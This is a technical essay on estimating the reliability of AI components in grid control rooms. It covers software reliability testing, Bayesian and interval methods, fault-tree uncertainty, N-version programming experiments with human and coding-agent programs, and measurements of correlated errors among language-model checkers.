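Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined how long the tests must run and then considered two ways to avoid such long tests. The first was to fit a trend to the growing intervals between failures as engineers remove faults, and extrapolate it. But at very low failure rates, the intervals become too long to observe. The second was to build a highly reliable system from several less reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will very rarely fail in the same hour, and testing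 each for 300,000 hours is feasible. But this depends on independence, and a shared fault that appears once in 100 million hours would be enough to miss the target. Ruling out that fault takes 300 million hours of testing, so showing that the programs fail independently is as impractical as testing a single highly reliable program.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reasoned from the analyst's beliefs. An analyst who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing can give it only about even odds of running for another t hours. A failure-free year therefore supports about a 50% chance of another such year, which falls far short of supporting a claim about a billion hours. They also examined other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and concluded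 that these could not justify such a claim either. Both papers claim that testing cannot identify extremely reliable software before it goes into service, though neither denies that such software may exist.

Most AI components in power grids don't need to be this reliable, because other equipment and people can catch their errors before they cause an outage. It is easy to test whether a checker misses 5% of errors. But the argument applies when an analyst multiplies several moderate rates to get a very small one, because the small rate then depends on an assumption about joint failures that would take as long to test as the rate itself.

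### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, and Bayesian inference gives them a way to use that knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the standard formula. After n failure-free demands, the analyst's confidence that the failure rate is at most b is

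Pr(rate ≤ b and n demands without failure) / Pr(n demands without failure)

The prior is the weak point of Bayesian inference, because few analysts can defend a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood later helped to develop, the analyst states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000", and then calculates the worst result across all priors consistent with that statement. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the analyst specifies more of the prior.

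Suppose an analyst has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, a less demanding figure. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above b, where a bad component has the best chance of passing the tests. The confidence after n failure-free demands is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1 in 1,000, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

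| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the number of test demands required by almost three-quarters, compared with 2,995 under the classical bound. Weak prior evidence does not reduce the number, partly because the Bayesian result is a direct statement of confidence in the component and therefore requires more testing.

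The method does little to reduce the testing needed to establish ultra-high reliability. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 10 billion hours and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in a billion hours. The analyst still needs 830 million failure-free hours. Running 1,000 copies for ten years without a failure would raise the confidence from 90% to only 90.7%. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from the earlier evidence, which is close to what Littlewood and Strigini had argued.

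For conventional software, some of that evidence concerns how the manufacturer produced it. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes British nuclear practice, which combines an assessment of the manufacturer's methods with independent checks such as statistical testing. For AI, Stroud lists as open questions what good production practice would be and whether independent checks can go beyond treating the component as a black box. Until engineers settle these questions, an analyst will struggle to justify 90% prior confidence in an AI component.

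*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, a conservative analyst's confidence can eventually fall as successes accumulate. In a simplified example, an analyst gives 90% probability to a good component, which fails independently once in 10,000 demands on average. The other 10% is for the possibility that the component fails on one in 100 kinds of demand and the test mistakenly repeats a single kind. After 3,000 successes, the analyst's confidence in the good component falls to 87%, and after 30,000 it falls to 31%. A good component should have failed about three times by then, so a flawed test better explains the lack of failures.

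### Inputs, repeated runs and model updates

Computing time is less of a constraint when testing a language model than when testing a flight computer, because operators can run a million queries in parallel. Choosing queries that represent actual use is harder. The 3/n bound applies only when the mix of cases in use matches the mix in the test. If 3,000 failure-free tests of a grid checker include 60 storm cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for that mix but about 5% during storms, when a missed error may do the most damage.

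The profile is especially important for AI components because their failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues gave three small language models arithmetic word problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. In one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. An operator whose work often involved that fraction would see a far higher failure rate than the test average. Taking a majority vote over many answers from the same model filtered out occasional errors but not consistent ones.

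Even without such extreme clusters, a different mix of work can change the failure rate several-fold. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions in one reading test correctly but only 55% in another. If the share of its work resembling the harder test rose from 10% to 90%, with the rest resembling the easier one, its failure rate would rise from about 13% to 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the two tests, the same change would raise the failure rate only from 11% to 15%.

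Running the same input many times is also a poor substitute for testing many inputs. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that their 267 calls covered only nine chemical substances, so the effective sample size lies somewhere between 9 and 267. A failure-free record would give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1.1% for 267 independent tests, but 28% for nine.

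When a model is updated, old test results may no longer apply. The best evidence on this comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model before its release. They kept the earlier part of each conversation, let the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in actual traffic. When GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of those 11, replaying conversations predicted the new rate better than assuming no change. Over all 20 kinds, it was not significantly better than assuming no change.

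A rate measured before an update may still be useful afterwards, but an operator can't tell which rates have changed without new tests. Across three releases, the rates predicted by replay and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was still a factor of 21, for a behaviour with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an observed rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as a mismatch in how the replies were generated or poorly simulated tools. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the replay environment had been a perfect copy.

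A grid operator could test an updated model by replaying a year of logged alarms and network states. This would show how the model responds to ordinary conditions, but a year's log may contain no major emergency. The replay would also miss any failure that develops over several steps as the grid reacts to the model's first instruction.

### Interval estimates for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method that accounts for the operational profile, which is how often each kind of task occurs in use. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated profile. The analyst divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The method treats success in one subdomain as partial evidence about the others in the same domain, but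 it treats different domains as unrelated. The overall success rate is the average of the subdomain rates, weighted by the profile.

The result is an interval estimate, a lower and an upper bound for cases in which the evidence does not justify a single number. HIP-LLM obtains it by repeating the calculation with many different priors. For example, suppose the prior for a single component is equivalent to one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. If the component passes ten real tests without failing, its estimated failure rate lies between 1/14 and 3/14, or 7% and 21%. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the range is 0.1% to 0.3%. The interval is much narrower, but the upper bound is still three times the lower bound, because a record without failures provides little information about how rare failures are.

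In the experiments, four commercial models answered questions from four public benchmarks. The expected chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%. At those rates, a model would complete ten tasks in a row about 11% to 25% of the time. These figures describe the benchmarks rather than real use, because the researchers had no usage data and weighted each kind of task by dataset size.

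Simulations also tested HIP-LLM against a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct profile, its widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. An ordinary Bayesian calculation gave 54.9% to 60.6%, so the range of priors made little difference. Using dataset sizes in place of the true profile produced a narrower interval, from 55.3% to 59.4%, even though the weights were wrong. The simulations with larger samples are harder to interpret because, in two of the three cases, the printed range for the median lies entirely below the printed 90% interval, which is impossible for quantities calculated from the same distributions.

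HIP-LLM, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and explicitly excludes agents that carry memory between tasks. It therefore doesn't cover an AI assistant that follows a grid disturbance over several hours, unless the analyst treats the whole disturbance as one task, which leaves very few tasks to count. The analyst also needs to define failure, usually without a written specification of what the language model should do.

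### Estimating rare outputs

Several recent methods estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer runs than direct sampling. One of them, importance sampling, tests the inputs most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in actual use, then weights the results to correct for this. If an input appears 20 times as often in testing as in actual use, each failure on it counts as one-twentieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues used several rounds of testing to find the failure-prone inputs. In the best case, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision, though most of the savings were below a factor of ten. The method works well only if failures are concentrated on a few inputs. It also requires a known distribution of inputs, which the researchers had because they wrote the input templates themselves.

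A language model can also give different answers to the same input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They sampled from a version of the model altered to give such answers more often, then reweighted the results to correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. However, rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a utility that rents its model is unlikely to have.

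*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from the model's answers alone. The method breaks the event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten produces an answer above a first level of severity, one in ten of those exceeds a second level, and one in ten of those exceeds a third, the probability of exceeding the third level is 1 in 1,000. Each stage concentrates the search on inputs that passed the previous level, so the method can take as few as 200 runs. The inputs come from an artificial distribution that a second language model helps to define. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. An analyst therefore could not use them as basic event probabilities in a fault tree.

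Extrapolation can also estimate the risk of failures that no test has produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a given unwanted behaviour. They took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them to a scale on which extreme value theory predicts a straight line, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. Over a wider set of conditions the figure was 72%, and the forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

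This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but a tenfold error in a basic event's probability can change the ranking of cut sets. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Beyond that range, the forecast depends on the line staying straight. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to extrapolating from software failures, because checking the trend at very low rates requires the long test that the extrapolation was meant to replace.

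### Carrying the uncertainty through the fault tree

An analyst who has only an interval for each component's failure rate can still calculate an interval for the system's failure probability. In a fault tree of AND, OR and voting gates, raising a component's failure rate never makes the top event less likely. Setting every rate to its lower bound therefore gives the lowest possible probability of the top event, and setting every rate to its upper bound gives the highest.

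Suppose each of the 20 AI functions in the control room has a failure rate between 0.1% and 2% a month. If the functions fail independently, the chance of at least one wrong instruction in a month is between 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰) and 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the analyst also doesn't know how the failures depend on each other, the range widens to 0.1%–40%.

The checkers add more uncertainty. Suppose each independently misses between 1% and 15% of errors. The 2-of-3 vote then fails between 0.03% and 6.1% of the time. Multiplying the bounds for the two branches gives a top event probability between 0.0006% and 2% a month, or between one event in 14,000 years and one in four years. The original estimate of one in 120 years lies inside this range, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer it to the other values.

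Even with such a wide interval, the design passes if one event in four years would be acceptable, provided that the bounds and the independence assumptions hold. If that rate would be unacceptable, the operator can see which tests would help most. Lowering the checkers' upper bound from 15% to 5% cuts the top event's upper bound from 2% to 0.24%, while halving the functions' upper bound to 1% cuts the top event's bound only to 1.1%. The confidence that two upper limits both hold may be as low as 90%, even if each holds with 95% confidence.

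Analysts who prefer probability distributions to intervals usually draw the rates by Monte Carlo simulation, as the reactor analysts did in 1975. Drawing a separate rate for each identical component is a mistake. If three checkers are copies of one model whose miss rate is unknown, each draw should use the same rate for all three. Risk analysts call this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation. It exists even if the checkers' misses would be independent once the rate was known.

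Suppose the miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, averaging 5%. If each of the three components' rates is drawn separately, the 2-of-3 vote fails 0.7% of the time on average, the same as if the rate were known to be 5%. If all three share one draw, the vote fails either 0.03% or 2.3% of the time, averaging 1.2%. The average is higher because the vote's failure probability grows roughly with the square of the miss rate, so a 9% rate raises the average more than a 1% rate lowers it. The effect grows with the uncertainty. Reactor studies commonly use a lognormal distribution for failure rates. If such a distribution gives a 5% chance that the rate is more than ten times its median, the average probability that two identical components both fail is about seven times the square of the average rate.

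Drawing a separate rate for each of the 20 functions joined by an OR gate distorts the range of results more than the average. Suppose the functions share a monthly rate that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of at least one wrong instruction in a month is then either 2% or 33%. If the analyst instead draws 20 separate rates, the high and low values largely cancel. About 96% of the results then fall between 13% and 25%, so the analyst would report a fairly precise estimate that excludes both possible answers.

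## Experiments on independently written software

To calculate how shared failures affect a redundant system, an analyst needs observations of how often its components fail together. Software engineers have collected such observations for 40 years through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the versions run at once, and a voter passes on the majority's output. The method dates from the late 1970s and imitates redundant hardware. Its early advocates expected that separately written programs would rarely make the same error on the same input.

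### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this expectation with 27 student programmers at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out common faults.

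All 27 programs then processed the same million random inputs. The researchers counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from the corresponding value from a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases. The students' programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, joint failures would have occurred on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. A shared teacher does not explain it either, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities.

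One such fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle between them is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end point. More than one student checked only for zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four students made a different mistake. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This mistake made two or more of the four programs fail together on only eight inputs. The number of components that share a weakness therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often they will fail together.

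### The dispute over redundancy

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a co-inventor of the method, and three of his former students. They argued that students working alone on a short class project had not followed a proper N-version process, and that more rigorous development and testing would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programming languages, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

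In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code instead of coincident failures. Such a count can miss coincident failures, since several faults in the Knight and Leveson programs looked unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers little room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that failures were also not independent in a NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that project.

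The critics argued more convincingly that the size of the effect may not be typical. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the missile program may be close to a worst case because its logic contains many OR gates. An error in one input to an OR gate changes the output only when all the other inputs are false. Since every version receives the same data, this tends to happen in all of them at once, so their errors become visible together even if they arose independently. Bishop estimates that this effect alone could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred. He also reports a later flight-control experiment with a tighter process, in which 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after the second round of acceptance testing. The OR-gate effect is still relevant to infrastructure because alarm and protection logic often has the same form.

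Neither side had shown that redundancy was useless, and Knight and Leveson explicitly said they had not claimed it was. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated how every possible group of three programs from the 1986 experiment would have performed under majority voting. On average, a single program failed on 698 inputs per million and a voted triple on 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, an average triple would have failed on only about one input per million. Voting was well worth having, but it left more than 30 times as many failures as it would have if failures were independent. In terms of the beta-factor model, about 5% of a program's failures were shared failures that voting could not correct.

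Les Hatton concluded in 1997 that three ordinary programs could achieve reliability more cheaply than one excellent program, and that the advantage would grow as reliability targets became stricter. Littlewood and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. When they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one by one, the gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 and then rose to 59 after ten removals. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from about 2 to 64 depending on the operating conditions, and was mostly smaller where the programs were more reliable. The gain measured on one set of programs is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another, even when both sets do the same job.

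### The repetition with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare because three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs on their own, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026 the software engineer Martyn Thomas warned in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that several language models might make the same mistakes, as people who were taught similarly do. He wanted more research before anyone called the method adequate for safety applications.

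A direct test appeared the same month. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve delivered no usable program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave wrong answers.

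The 48 programs then processed a million random inputs. Of the programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. This is 3.7 times the expected number, whereas the ratio in 1986 was ten. The lower ratio does not mean that the agents' failures were less alike, because the count includes each input only once, whether two programs fail on it or 20.

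In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing a separate set of ten. By comparison, no input in the 1986 experiment caused more than eight programs to fail. Programs with identical failures came from different agent systems and were written in different languages, so varying the agent system or the language did not reliably prevent shared failures.

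Most failures occurred in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be enormous, while the diameter of the second is only the distance between the outermost points. Fewer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows programmers to test an angle in two ways. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different results near the threshold when precision is limited.

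Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle test better than the circle test, where the specification was hard to implement but the agents used the wrong geometry. Clearer wording can remove an ambiguity, but a passage that is hard to implement needs tests aimed at the likely mistake, and adding more versions is not a substitute for either.

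### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues also evaluated all 17,296 possible triples of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a voted triple, about a factor of three. They describe this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the standard calculation, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted about 0.3 failures per triple, which is hundreds of times too low.

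The factor of three depends heavily on the worst program, which produced more than half of all failures. Any two sound programs could outvote it. The published figures imply that without this program, voting would have reduced the mean only from about 173 to 123. Voting had little effect on the main shared fault. A randomly chosen program had a 37.5% chance of containing it, and a randomly chosen triple had a 31% chance of containing it in at least two programs.

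The vote never failed in 11,844 of the triples, or 68%. This is weaker evidence for redundancy than it appears, because 10,296 of those triples could not have failed: at least two of their three programs had no failures of their own. In 2,925 of these, all three programs were failure-free, so the vote had nothing to correct. In the other 7,371, the vote provided a real benefit by overruling the one faulty program.

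The remaining 7,000 triples contained two or three faulty programs. Voting prevented every failure in 1,548 of them and let at least one through in the other 5,452, or 78%. Voting among the agents' programs thus worked well when only one program in a triple was faulty and poorly when two or three were.

The 11,844 triples are also not separate trials, since they reuse the same 48 programs for the same task. For any one triple, a million inputs without a failure support a 95% upper limit of about three failures per million inputs. This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way.

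Bishop pointed out the main limitation of such counts in 1995. If each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a triple also has a 50% chance of a fault-free majority. If each has a 90% chance, the triple's chance rises to 97%. Redundancy offers the most assurance when the individual programs are already good, although it can also mask faults that differ between programs. In the 2026 experiment, an operator able to run the million-input test could have achieved the same record by choosing one of the 27 failure-free programs, which included all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex system.

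### Two larger studies of generated code

Two studies from July 2026 tested more programs on other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined majority voting on many programming problems. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) used only three problems but compared language models with thousands of human programmers. It studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail. Such a pair would correspond to two checkers in a control room that can each block an instruction.

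| | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | 14 |
| Languages | Python, C++, Java, C, Rust | C, C++, Java, Pascal |
| Tasks | 224 contest problems | 3 contest problems |
| Arrangement | Majority vote of 3 or 5 | Pair that fails only if both fail |
| Joint failures | More than under independence | Usually more than under independence |
| Mixing models | Helped most | Not compared separately |
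| Mixing languages | Helped slightly | Often helped, sometimes greatly |

Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of the remaining programs, they compared the overlap in failures with the overlap expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did, so redundancy was weaker on the inputs where individual programs were more likely to fail.

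Single programs failed at least one test for a problem in 12% of cases, compared with 10% for groups of three and 9% for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their programs had failed independently. This figure was 27% for groups built from a single model and 44% for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

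The best pairing of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but its stronger member, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. Mixing models reduces shared failures but can also bring in a weaker model, so an operator choosing between a mixed and a single-model design has to compare their total failure rates. Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same underlying mistake. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, and in one problem they found 16 distinct patterns of failure among 34 programs, most of them due to the same flawed approach.

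Almeida and colleagues measured how much less often a pair of programs fails than a single program. Pairs of generated programs usually failed more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as did pairs of human-written programs. On one task, for programs with an average failure probability of 1 in 100,000, a pair of generated programs failed 119 times less often than a single program, a pair of human-written programs 212 times less often, and a pair with one of each 407 times less often. If failures were independent, a pair would have failed 100,000 times less often.

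The mixed pairs did well because human-written and model-written programs often failed on different inputs. On three-quarters of the test cases for another task, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. This supports backing up an AI component with a conventional one instead of a second AI component. However, the human-written programs came from an archive that predates the routine use of AI in programming, and code that people write today with AI assistance may differ less from code written by models.

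Some of the study's gains are much larger and deserve less weight. Pairing generated C++ and Java programs on one task improved reliability 44,378-fold, compared with the 20,000-fold expected if the programs failed independently. To reach such low failure rates, the researchers progressively removed the worst programs until most of those left had no observed failures, so a few remaining faults determine the result. Almeida and colleagues warn about this, and call one improvement of more than 2.9 million-fold misleading because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human-written program. When they grouped all valid programs by a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, pairs of generated programs improved reliability less than fivefold.

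The effect of mixing languages varied across the 2026 experiments. Mixing did not prevent identical failures in the missile program, helped a little on average across 224 problems, and sometimes helped greatly across a set of three. The average over 224 problems is the best guide for an unstudied task. The evidence for mixing models is stronger, but it comes mainly from one study. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and expect any selection of models to become outdated within months.

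### From test programs to a running grid

In all these experiments, the correct answer for every input was known, usually from a reference program. A grid operator can likewise check a demand forecast against the next day's consumption. But after an operator follows an AI tool's advice in an emergency, nobody knows for certain what the alternative would have done. Without correct answers, the operator can count disagreements between components but not shared errors, because components that make the same error agree. For example, the 18 programs with the common fault would have given the same answers as one another on all 419 inputs.

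The inputs also differed from those of a grid, because the computer generated each one at random, whereas conditions on a grid persist. Knight and Leveson drew the inputs from a profile that engineers at Boeing considered realistic, and estimated that a million such unusual events would take about 20 years to occur. The main shared fault in the repetition affected about one input in 2,400. If those inputs had represented a type of heatwave, a voter whose versions mostly had the fault could have been wrong for days in succession, and the average failure rate would not have shown this.

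Testing versions against a reference program does not reveal errors in the specification they all share. If that specification is wrong, every program that follows it counts as correct. For this reason, Bishop suggested that it may make more sense to use safeguards that work in different ways than to write several versions of one safeguard. AI components can make such errors harder to detect, because a model that learned its task from data may have no written specification to review.

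The experiments also tested programs that do not change once written. An operator can test such a program, correct it and keep it, even if an AI agent wrote it. A language model acting as the checker makes a new judgement for each instruction. How often those judgements will be wrong together cannot be estimated from how often model-written programs fail together.

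## Measurements of shared errors among AI models

Researchers can measure how often AI checkers are wrong together by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and on Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

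Errors matched more often when both models were accurate. On Helm, the researchers' regression gives a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A shared developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy adds five points, less than a shared developer (seven) or a shared base architecture (eight). A higher match rate makes it less likely that comparing two models' answers will reveal when both are wrong. It doesn't mean that accurate models are wrong together more often, because they also make fewer errors.

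Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A utility that bought one checker from each company would, in practice, get little more protection than from a single checker.

### Agreement, correlation and the beta factor

Fault tree analysis requires the probability that several components fail on the same demand. Several statistics have similar names but measure something else. Suppose two checkers judge the same 1,000 wrong instructions. Each misses 50, including 12 that both miss, leaving 912 that both catch.

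| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | (912 + 12) / 1,000 | 92.4% |
| Agreement when both err | 12 / 12 | 100% |
| Joint failure rate | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Correlation of failures | (0.012 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) | 0.20 |
| Beta factor | Fitted to the joint failure rate | About 0.21 |

If the checkers' misses were independent, they would share 2.5 misses on average instead of 12, but their overall agreement would fall only slightly, to 90.5%. An operator who monitored agreement would barely notice a nearly fivefold difference in joint failures. Measuring how often the checkers agree when both err does not help either. They can only approve or reject, so when both are wrong about a wrong instruction, both have approved it and they always agree.

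Correlation is closer to what the analyst needs, but it has to be combined with the error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relation for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ as:

Pr(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, the probability that both miss an error is 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0475, or 1.2%. The correlation between a weak checker and a strong one can be low even if the weak one misses every error that the strong one misses, because the highest possible correlation depends on the error rates. If one checker misses 5% of errors and the other 1%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.44.

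For two similar components that seldom fail, a beta factor fitted to the joint failure rate is close to the correlation, as in the table. In larger groups, the beta factor and the correlation can differ widely, because pairwise figures do not determine how often the whole group fails together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen writes this all-wrong rate as β, but it is not the beta factor. The average correlation was 0.53 when Chen calculated it from the record of right and wrong answers, and 0.78 when he estimated it for the underlying tendencies that such statistical models assume. An earlier version of his analysis used the first figure where the second belonged,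 which made the prediction look 32 times too low instead of about 2.5 times.

The answer format also affects measured rates of joint failure. When models chose from a list of options, each of 79 science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When they had to write their own answers, all the models got the same ten questions wrong. With many models and few options, at least one model may guess the right answer. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate joint failure rates for AI agents that write their own commands.

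### Votes against the best single model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

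The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, an error rate of about 25%. The vote cut that to 16%, and only four models did better alone. Voting is useful to an operator who doesn't know which model is best, but an operator with a good test that resembles the work can simply use the model that scores highest. The five questions that every model missed are weak evidence of shared ignorance. One depended on a document that the models did not have, the researchers called another ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested point of legal doctrine.

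In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

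All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of those pairs, and their wrong labels differed on the other 22. This matters for components with more than two possible outputs, because a system can stop and ask for help when no answer has a majority, but a unanimous wrong answer would not trigger that check. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9% of them.

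Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k judges into an effective number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

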